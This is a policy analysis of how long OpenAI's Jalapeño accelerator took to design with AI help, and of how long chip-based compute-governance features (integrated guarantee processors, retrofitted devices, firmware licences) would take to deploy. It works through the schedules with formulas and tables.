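About 41 months pass between the first hires and the arrival of most of the chips, 16 before tape-out and 25 after. The nine months that OpenAI advertises are 22% of the total. If AI had reduced them to zero, the programme would have been about 1.28 times as fast (41/32). Most of the chips would have arrived around March 2027 instead of December, provided that the factories had room for them nine months earlier.

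Design time matters more to someone who needs only the first few systems. The timeline to the end of 2026 is 29 months, and more than half of that is before tape-out.

The dates after August 2026 are still plans. In June, Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to start using the first chips commercially by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By August, OpenAI was promising a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). No first deployment seems to have been announced by early December. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects full production only in early 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* (2026).

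### Nine months, 16 months and 20 months

The published durations differ mostly because they have different start and end points. OpenAI's nine months start with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues count 16 months because they include about seven more months of hiring and architecture work. IEEE Spectrum's figure of under 20 months runs from concept to first chip, so it includes manufacturing the samples but not volume production.

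A second nine-month period adds to the confusion. Shan and colleagues say the August benchmarks came "just 9 months into the program", which is correct only if the programme began at tape-out.

It is less clear when the first samples reached the lab. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI had spent three months on bring-up by late August, which suggests the samples arrived in May, six months after tape-out. That would be near the fast end of the usual range for a leading accelerator. But according to the timeline at Hot Chips, OpenAI's coding model was running in early 2026. If it was running on the chip, the samples must have come back about four months after tape-out, and the factory presumably gave them very high priority.

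The starting point also affects how much time OpenAI appears to have saved. 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026) says designing a high-performance custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months. Compared with that, nine months is a saving of nine to 15 months. But if the usual figure includes hiring and architecture, it should be compared with OpenAI's 16 months instead, which reduces the saving to two to eight months.

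The project also took longer than outsiders expected. In early 2025 TechSpot relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI would send its design to TSMC in the coming months and that mass production would begin in 2026. OpenAI taped out the chip in November, and production will mostly happen in 2027. Reuters may have been too optimistic, or OpenAI may have changed the design.

### What the AI models contributed

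OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, around the start of the nine months, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). The models reworked adders, multipliers, circuits that convert between number formats, and the division of work between clock cycles. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's lab, regard the short schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design.

The size of that acceleration is harder to establish. The most specific estimate comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans*. He says human experts already expected many of the models' improvements, but about 20 of those improvements would have taken another month to find. He also says the models took weeks off the schedule. If the models saved one month in total, the same team would have needed ten months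 without AI, which would still have been very fast.

That estimate may leave out a good deal of the time AI saved. OpenAI says AI also let the team explore more implementations and shortened each round of design, measurement and verification. At Hot Chips, Ho and colleagues said they started without a complete specification. They simulated the workload, wrote RTL, checked its function and layout, and revised the design based on the results. They made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze. Shorter rounds would save time throughout the project, and Brockman's list of optimisations would not include that saving. But OpenAI has not published how long a round took with and without AI.

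The engineers also used a conventional tool, XLS, a language for describing circuits at a higher level than Verilog. Software can work out how to divide a calculation written in XLS between clock cycles. This makes late changes easier, whether a person or a model proposes them, so XLS probably accounts for some of the time saved.

The gains in circuit area have better evidence behind them, although the published figures don't quite match:

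| Part of the chip | Reported in August 2026 | Reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% smaller | About 10% less standard-cell area |
| Vector unit | 8% smaller | About 13% less standard-cell area |

The August figures come from Shan and colleagues, and the November ones are OpenAI's own estimates, as 凤凰网科技 reports them. The difference for the vector unit may come from what each figure includes. If standard cells filled about 60% of the unit and memories and gaps filled the rest, a 13% saving in cell area would make the whole unit 8% smaller. A matrix unit consists mostly of arithmetic circuits, so the two measures would be closer for that unit. OpenAI may also have revised its estimate.

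Gains on single circuits were sometimes larger. Ho and colleagues reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline for one circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but the matrix unit shrank by only 10%. The saving for the complete chip must be smaller still, because memory connections, networking and control circuits also take up space. OpenAI says tests on the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements, which makes them more convincing than results from synthesis software alone.

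Saving area was valuable because the main die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print at once, so the team could not enlarge it to make room for more arithmetic. OpenAI says the smaller circuits let it fit more computing power into the chip "on schedule", so it is claiming a better chip on the same date. Without the models, OpenAI could have taped out a slightly slower Jalapeño in November 2025.

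### Broadcom, experience and money

OpenAI did the core design, but Broadcom turned it into a physical chip and supplied networking expertise. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* attributes the speed to a decade of Broadcom's packaging work and its years of building custom accelerators for other customers. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom could reuse its own logic. Reusing a working block saves the time to write it and much of the time to verify it, with no AI involved.

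Ho also brought unusual experience. According to 新智元, Ho spent nearly nine years at Google, where several of the TPU projects worked on the first attempt and Ho helped develop machine-learning methods for chip design. Before that, Ho co-founded the EDA software company 0-In. Engineers with this background know which shortcuts are safe, and a new governance team would probably struggle to hire many of them.

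The chip's purpose made some decisions easier. Jalapeño had to run language models well, but it did not have to support old software or be equally good at training. OpenAI's researchers could tell the designers directly what the models needed. Because OpenAI was both the designer and the main customer, it could settle disputed requirements internally.

Shan and colleagues credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team as well as AI. Money alone is evidently not enough, since they also say Meta and Microsoft have worked on accelerators for much longer without establishing successful programmes. Nobody designed a second Jalapeño with the same team, budget and partner but without AI, so the contribution of each factor cannot be measured exactly. The evidence supports the claim that AI saved at least some weeks, but not that it accounts for the whole difference between nine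 months and two years.

### Fast software, slow production

AI may have saved more time after tape-out, in writing software for the chip. OpenAI used its Codex coding agent to get three open-weight models running at high performance within two months, though none had been in the production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks.

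Nvidia's Rubin accelerator offers a rough comparison for this stage. Its package design taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI's software matured faster. They base this partly on Nvidia not having let them run and publish the same tests, though a company can have other reasons to withhold early results. But in August 2026, ten months after tape-out, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Nvidia's existing supply chain and large share of TSMC's capacity probably mattered more at that point than how quickly either company could write software.

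In August OpenAI was still doing production qualification, and it planned to collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January 2027. Its next target is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. A pair of racks with 128 chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 625 pairs, or 80,000 chips. At the same power per chip, OpenAI's aim of ten gigawatts by 2029 would require about eight million chips. Factories and data-centre crews have to make and install each one, though Codex can prepare software for all of them at once.

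### Would today's models be faster?

Newer models could probably save more time, at least on the design. GPT-4o was an early model by the standards of late 2026, and models have improved quickly since. On one of OpenAI's two tests of improving existing RTL, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on average as GPT-6 Astra, a recent predecessor. OpenAI is also training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use EDA tools as a professional chip designer would, which could help with verification and layout as well as RTL. OpenAI's later work with AMD also suggests that newer models would save more time.

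Verkor forecasts three to six months for the most complex designs, which would be another large improvement on the nine months Jalapeño took from RTL to tape-out. If a repeat of Jalapeño took three months for that stage and nothing else changed, the whole programme would fall from 41 months to 35. The 25 months after tape-out would then make up 71% of the total instead of 61%.

OpenAI's second-generation chip should provide better evidence of AI's effect. It was "deep in development" in August 2026, when much stronger models were available than in early 2025. But the team will also have a working first chip to build on, so a shorter schedule would not show how much of the gain came from AI. Dates for each stage and the number of engineers working on it would make the comparison much more useful than another headline figure would.

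### A governance feature on the same schedule

Jalapeño had no governance feature that needed to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. OpenAI therefore spent none of the nine months negotiating with a regulator over what the chip should enforce, or proving that an operating licence or usage counter would resist tampering. OpenAI could also work around the chip's limitations in software, whereas a guarantee processor whose checks can be bypassed may be useless until someone fixes the hardware.

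Major changes as late as the day before the RTL freeze would also be riskier in a security feature. They could let a regulator correct a requirement, but each change might open a new way to attack the chip, and outside reviewers would have almost no time to look for it.

If the Jalapeño samples arrived in May, a security team that received them immediately would have had at most three months to find flaws in time for the chip's second version, B0, which was in the factory by late August 2026. The first version, A0, already ran at its target speed and power. B0 delivers about 25% more performance per watt and makes it easier to record what the chip is doing.

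Suppose the testers instead found a serious flaw in December 2026, and fixing it required changes to every layer. If that respin took 25 to 35 weeks, as estimated earlier, corrected samples would arrive between late May and early August 2027. Processing and packaging the first production wafers would take another 19 to 36 weeks, so corrected chips would start to reach customers between about October 2027 and April 2028. OpenAI would have to delay much of its planned output or install tens of thousands of accelerators with a feature it knew was broken.

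## Adding up the schedule for three governance features

If each step takes a typical amount of time, the first accelerators with a new governance block go into service about four and a half years after the decision to build it. Making the design work three times faster would cut that to a little over three years. Firmware for existing chips could arrive in about a year and a half, and a faster chip design tool would not shorten that. When the new chips arrive, most older accelerators will still be running, so a rule that has to cover them too will take longer to become effective.

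### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a flexHEG built into accelerators would take 3.7–7.9 years. This includes 1–4 years to get the change into all leading accelerator designs. The other 2.7–3.9 years run from the launch of the new generation until the old one is no longer useful for developing the most capable AI models.

They call the first figure rough. Nvidia does not publish its design timelines, and they mention that some sources estimate three years from design to rollout for a major architectural change. One year looks too short, since a leading accelerator takes 11 to 21 months just to go from tape-out to its first production chips. A manufacturer could meet that schedule only if the block were almost ready to tape out. The count also leaves out the time a government needs to decide what it wants, because it starts when the manufacturer begins active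 work.

The second figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. It found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI also reports that older generations fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction, but that figure uses a different threshold and starting point. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the chips that exist when a new generation launches would make up about 10% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Using Petrie and Aarne's range therefore means ignoring old chips once they provide 4–10% of all computing power. That is reasonable if the concern is who can compete with the leading developers, but less so if a rule forbids any training run above a fixed size.

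The April 2025 report set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned huge data centres for 2025–2030, and AI development after 2030 may still use that hardware. As of December 2026, the goal is out of reach for a block inside the accelerator. Even if every leading manufacturer had started when the report came out, the shortest estimate of 3.7 years would end around the start of 2029. A design that taped out today would yield its first production chips between about November 2027 and September 2028.

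Petrie and Aarne separately estimate 2–4 years for firmware or a retrofit, if integration is easy. A full-scale effort that began in April 2025 and went very well might therefore have met the goal. A new programme could still deliver a simple firmware or software feature, such as a location check, in 2027.

### A block inside the accelerator

A planner can make a more detailed estimate by listing the steps on the critical path. If step *i* normally takes *d<sub>i</sub>* months and a tool makes it *s<sub>i</sub>* times faster, the total is

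*T* = *d*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d<sub>n</sub>*/*s<sub>n</sub>*.

A step that AI doesn't affect has *s* = 1. If a tool produces work that takes longer to check, *s* can be below 1.

The table adds up the schedule for a guarantee processor inside a leading accelerator. It allows 21 months for design, the midpoint of the usual 18–24 months for a high-performance custom chip. The split between the three design steps is an assumption, and verification includes only the part that delays the rest of the project. The times for the factory steps are the midpoints of the ranges estimated earlier. The six months for requirements are a guess, and a treaty could easily take longer.

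| Step | Ordinary design (months) | Design three times faster | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RTL | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Verification | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Layout | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| First samples | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bring-up and one full respin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First production chips | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Installation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **53** | **39** | **32** |

The three-month installation time comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which uses a lag of one quarter between sale and operation as its main case and two quarters as an alternative. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year.

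Tripling design speed saves 14 months, and making design instant saves only seven more. Avoiding the full respin also saves seven months. A team that already has good design tools should therefore probably care more about finding faults before tape-out than about writing RTL even faster.

Assuming equal gains in all three design steps is also optimistic, because the evidence is better for faster RTL than for faster verification or layout. If RTL became five times faster and the other two steps 1.5 times faster, design would take just under ten months and the whole programme about 42.

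The factory steps are also uncertain, taking 17 to 29 months with one full respin. That 12-month spread is nearly as long as the time the threefold design gain saves. OpenAI planned for 13 months between tape-out and the first Jalapeño systems, half the 26 months in the table, so a rich company in a hurry can finish these steps faster for a limited number of chips.

Certification can add to the total. In the first column, the corrected samples are ready after 44 months, and certification takes about another year. If the law requires a certificate before manufacturers can ship, production chips that are ready in month 50 have to wait until month 56, and installation finishes in month 59.

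### A retrofitted device

Suppose a programme instead puts the guarantee processor on an FPGA on a network card. It then needs no new chip. The following durations are planning assumptions:

- six months for requirements
- 12 months to write and verify the RTL and fit it onto the FPGA
- four months to build prototype cards
- six months to test them in real servers and fix faults
- four months to manufacture the cards
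- six months to install them

That makes 38 months, or 30 if design becomes three times faster. But the device also needs a secure enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take one to three years for a simple tamper-evident version. If work on it starts once the requirements are settled, and it has to be ready before the cards go into production, the total is

*T* = 6 + max(12/*s* + 10, *E*) + 10,

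where *s* is the speed-up in design and *E* is the number of months for the enclosure. The "max" means that whichever takes longer, the card or the enclosure, sets the date.

| Time for the enclosure | Ordinary design (months) | Design three times faster | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 38 | 30 | 28 |
| 24 months | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 months | 52 | 52 | 52 |

If the enclosure takes two years, faster chip design saves no time. The programme would gain more by starting on the enclosure before the requirements are final, since any version has to withstand the heat of a data centre and allow for repairs.

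These totals are close to Petrie and Aarne's 2–4 years, but both depend on having enough people. Their roadmap for a network-card flexHEG needs at least 52–92 person-years. A team of 30 would take 21 to 37 months even if nobody had to wait for a colleague, and some people would have to wait because some projects depend on the results of others. A team that small would probably struggle to finish the card within the 22 months the formula allows before production.

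The FPGA may also prove too slow. Replacing it with a dedicated chip on an older process would add roughly nine to 14 months for first samples, one respin and production, even with priority at the factory. If the card cannot get reliable data from the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the feature in. The programme would then return to roughly the 53-month schedule, with part of the time already used.

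### New firmware

Firmware needs no chip design. Its schedule adds up to 18 months: six for requirements, four for writing the code, five for testing and attacks by outsiders, and three for rollout. That is longer than the year or so Avellar and Grunewald expect for a location check, but shorter than Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2–4 years for a fuller flexHEG. A coding tool that wrote the firmware three times faster would save less than three months, though it might save more if it also helped find flaws.

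The main advantage of firmware is that it can reach chips already in use. Its coverage depends on which manufacturers issue updates. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. An update from Nvidia alone would therefore leave up to 40% of that computing power uncovered, even if every Nvidia chip could run it.

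Owners also have to install the update. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are enough if the feature only produces evidence about how someone has used a chip, because the evidence can include the version of the rules. Enforcing a new limit is harder, so they propose a periodic licence that specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run. With three-month licences, an owner can delay an update by up to three months. But today's chips don't need such a licence, so an owner could keep running the old firmware unless a regulator or cloud provider checked.

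### How long old chips matter

A feature in new silicon has to wait for new chips to outweigh the old ones. Suppose total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years the total is *g<sup>t</sup>* times its original size, while the amount without the feature is unchanged. The uncovered share is therefore

1/*g<sup>t</sup>* = *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

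This simple model fits the past fairly well. Nvidia's Ampere generation first appears in Epoch AI's data in spring 2020. Two years later, pre-Ampere chips made up about a fifth of Nvidia's total, close to the 19% that the formula gives with *g* = 2.3.

The best value for *g* has changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. That growth has slowed since 2023, when Epoch AI puts it at roughly sixfold. The total computing power in use tripled in 2025, and its growth should approach 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their current rate.

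| Growth in computing power | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (all major designers since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold a year (latest rate for sales) | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.3-fold a year (Nvidia, 2019–2024) | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| Sales stop growing | 52% | 35% | 27% |

The last row assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold a year until the feature launches, then stay flat. Flat sales are a serious possibility. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, but sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the threshold implied by Petrie and Aarne's estimate is reached after about 2.5 to 3.5 years, slightly sooner than they calculated. With flat sales, old chips would still provide more than a quarter of all computing power after three years.

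The missed 2027 goal matters less if growth continues, because chips from before 2028 will soon be a small part of the total. If growth stops, those chips will remain important for years, which is the situation that worried Petrie and Aarne.

Adoption by only some manufacturers would be worse than slower growth. If a share *p* of new computing power has the feature, the uncovered share is

1 − *p*(1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>).

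With *p* = 0.6, roughly Nvidia's share, and 2.5-fold annual growth, 44% is still uncovered after three years, compared with 6% if every manufacturer takes part. At that value of *p*, the uncovered share can never fall below 40%. Getting a second and third manufacturer to cooperate therefore matters more than speeding up design by a few months.

Chip retirements should make only a small difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and recent sales make up most of the total.

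For some purposes, old chips lose their importance sooner. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, in two years today's largest data centre will have about 9% of the capacity of the largest one at that time. A company that has to train at a single site would find it hard to keep up using old hardware.

However, a small share can still be a large amount. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the total to grow two- to threefold in 2026. That would make 40 to 60 million, or about 24 to 35 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

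Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 50,000 H100s about 23 days at full speed. Those chips would be only about 0.1% of a total stock of 50 million. Regulators who set a fixed threshold therefore cannot rely on old chips becoming a small share of the total. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips and data centres, so that owners cannot gather chips that lack the feature at an unregistered site. Governments could start the registry long before the new chips are ready.

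### Deadlines of one to five years

Whether AI design tools matter depends heavily on the deadline. The table assumes that the clock starts with the decision to build the feature.

| Deadline | Firmware | Retrofitted device | Block inside the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Possible for a simple location check | Not ready | Not ready |
| 2 years | Ready | Not ready | Not ready |
| 3 years | Ready | Ready if design is faster and the enclosure takes about a year | Ready only if design takes almost no time |
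| 5 years | Ready | Ready | Ready, but only in new chips |

Better chip design tools don't change which of the three features can be ready within one or two years. The options for a deadline that short are firmware, software and measures that need no new technology, such as inspections.

A three-year deadline is borderline. Even if design becomes three times faster, the integrated block would be three months late, though avoiding the full respin as well would make it four months early. Promising a regulator this date would still be risky, because so few first chips work without a respin.

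AI design tools help most when the deadline is five years away. With ordinary design, the first chips with the feature are in service after 53 months, which leaves seven months for them to gain a share of total computing power. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 59% of it is still uncovered at the deadline. Making design three times faster leaves 21 months and lowers the uncovered share to 20%. With instant design, it is 12%. The real shares would be higher, because these figures require every manufacturer to finish at the same time and all new chips to have the feature from then on.

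The proposal in the US Congress could require security improvements about four years after enactment. A manufacturer that waited for the assessment, two years after enactment, would have 24 months. That is too short even if design were instant, because the steps from tape-out to installation take 26 months in the table. A manufacturer that started at enactment would have 48 months. It would finish five months late with ordinary design and nine months early with design three times faster, but it would have to guess what the department was going to require.

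### More chances to add a feature

Faster design could also let a government that misses one chip generation get its feature into the next one sooner, if manufacturers bring out new chips more often. If a designer freezes a new RTL every 24 months, the average wait between a requirement that arrives at a random time and the next freeze is 12 months. A 12-month cycle would cut that wait to six months.

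This is a gain, but some companies already have much of it. Google's tape-outs of three recent TPUs were 13 months apart, and halving that interval would reduce the average wait by only about three months. More frequent designs also don't help a government if the manufacturer has no reason to include the feature.

More frequent designs also do not bring corrections sooner. Suppose the first samples arrive seven months after tape-out and outside testers need a year to find a serious flaw, so the designers learn of it in month 19. Whether they tape out a new design every 12 months or every 24, their next chance to fix it is in month 24. The 12-month cycle adds a generation of chips with the same flaw, taped out in month 12.

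A stronger objection is that the same tools also speed up the design of accelerators without the feature. If new chips improve faster, more uncovered computing power accumulates before the feature arrives. At 2.5-fold annual growth, cutting the lead time from 53 months to 39 reduces that amount by about two-thirds. But if AI design tools also raised growth to about 3.5-fold a year, that reduction would disappear.

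Better design alone seems unlikely to produce such a large increase, because factories, packaging and memory already limit output. A better circuit gets more computing power from each wafer, but OpenAI's improvement of up to 14% in parts of AMD's GPU is far below the extra 40% a year needed. The argument for faster design is therefore probably right about the amount of uncovered hardware.

Faster chip design helps less if the deadline itself depends on AI progress. Suppose a government wants a feature before AI reaches some dangerous capability, which it expects in 60 months. With a lead time of 53 months, it has seven months to spare. If AI then makes chip design three times faster but also brings the capability forward to month 36, the feature takes 39 months and arrives three months late. AI progress has cut the lead time by 26% but the time available by 40%. Better software can speed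 up AI research, whereas most of the hardware schedule is factory work. A planner should therefore not assume that faster AI progress will shorten the hardware schedule enough to meet the earlier deadline.

### Preparing before the decision

Lead time starts with the decision, so work done beforehand shortens it. Suppose governments and manufacturers have already agreed on most of the requirements, so confirming them takes one month instead of six. Suppose also that an audited guarantee processor is available, which cuts the design work from 21 months to 12, most of them spent connecting it to the accelerator, and that earlier test chips have exposed enough faults that a full respin isn't needed.

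| Programme | Ordinary design (months) | Design three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Without preparation | 53 | 39 |
| With preparation | 32 | 24 |

On these assumptions, preparation alone saves as much time as instant design would. With both preparation and faster tools, a programme could meet a two-year deadline that it would miss with only one of them.

The RTL is a good place to start. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already provide security hardware that a guarantee processor could use, and Aarne and Petrie note that governments and philanthropists could easily increase these projects' limited resources. A design needs a long public review before rival states will trust it, so starting early makes sense even if an AI tool can write the RTL in a week. Reviewers can also settle in advance how the block connects to a typical accelerator, though each manufacturer will still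 have to adapt it.

IFP's proposed three-year programme would cover part of this work. If it started in early 2027, its prototype would be ready around early 2030, in time to shorten a hardware programme that begins then.

Test chips would come next. Petrie and Aarne want engineers to manufacture the guarantee processor on its own and have outsiders attack it. Engineers could use a cheaper, older process for this chip. A test chip can reveal flaws in the random number generator, the key storage or the defences against voltage attacks. It can't show whether an accelerator sends the right signals to the guarantee processor, so some risk of a respin remains.

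Some of the cheapest work is measurement. Petrie and Aarne suggest studying how often operators have to repair accelerators, which largely determines whether a sealed enclosure is practical. They also want exact timings for when an accelerator carries out instructions and changes its memory, because a guarantee processor has to keep up. A small team could begin both studies now on existing hardware. A bad result from either would show early that a retrofit won't work.

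A separate guarantee processor needs only a few wafers, so reserving factory capacity for it would be cheap. For an accelerator, a programme would have to reserve leading-edge wafers, packaging and memory together. Governments would have to pay for capacity they might not use, or persuade a chip company to assign some of its own.

The largest gain would come from dormant blocks. A manufacturer could put the guarantee processor into its accelerators now and leave it switched off until a law or treaty calls for it. Chips with the block would then start replacing older ones before the decision instead of after it. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new accelerator had the block for two years before a government decided to use it, 84% of computing power would already have it at the time of the decision. If the firmware to activate it took another year, 94% would have it by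 the time it could be switched on.

Dormant blocks take up area on every chip, and buyers may object to hardware that could later restrict them. Attackers can study a block for years before anyone activates it. Owners might also refuse to install the firmware that activates it, unless the chip has needed a regular licence from the beginning. A dormant block is therefore easier to justify for features that owners may want themselves, such as proving to a customer which model they ran. Even so, a dormant block is probably the most useful preparation if a government expects to need an integrated feature within three years of deciding on it.

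A programme can also introduce the features in stages. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology and replace it later. Firmware could provide a location check or a basic licence while engineers develop the retrofit and the integrated block. Using the first version would probably reveal mistakes in the requirements before engineers freeze the RTL.

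### Signs of an unrealistic plan

For new leading-edge silicon, a company needs about nine months after tape-out to produce the first production chips, even if there are no serious faults and it starts production wafers as soon as the samples arrive. A plan to have a new block in accelerators within a year of the decision would therefore leave about three months for requirements, design, verification and installation. AI might make that possible for a small block in a laboratory demonstration, but not for a security feature in a leading accelerator.

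Some plans look shorter only because they leave out the negotiations at the start or everything after tape-out. Others apply the speed-up from one task to the whole project. A tool that writes RTL ten times faster would cut the 53-month programme to about 45 months, but applying that speed-up to the whole programme would give about five.

A planner should also ask which manufacturer has agreed to take part, who has reserved the packaging and memory, and how long the enclosure will take. If nobody can answer, the dates are based on guesses. A schedule that allows no time for a respin also needs an explanation.

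Even if all new chips have the feature by 2030, most installed computing power could still lack it that year. A useful plan includes the expected share of installed computing power with the feature each year, a list of which manufacturers have agreed to add it and which haven't, and an account of what will happen to the old chips.
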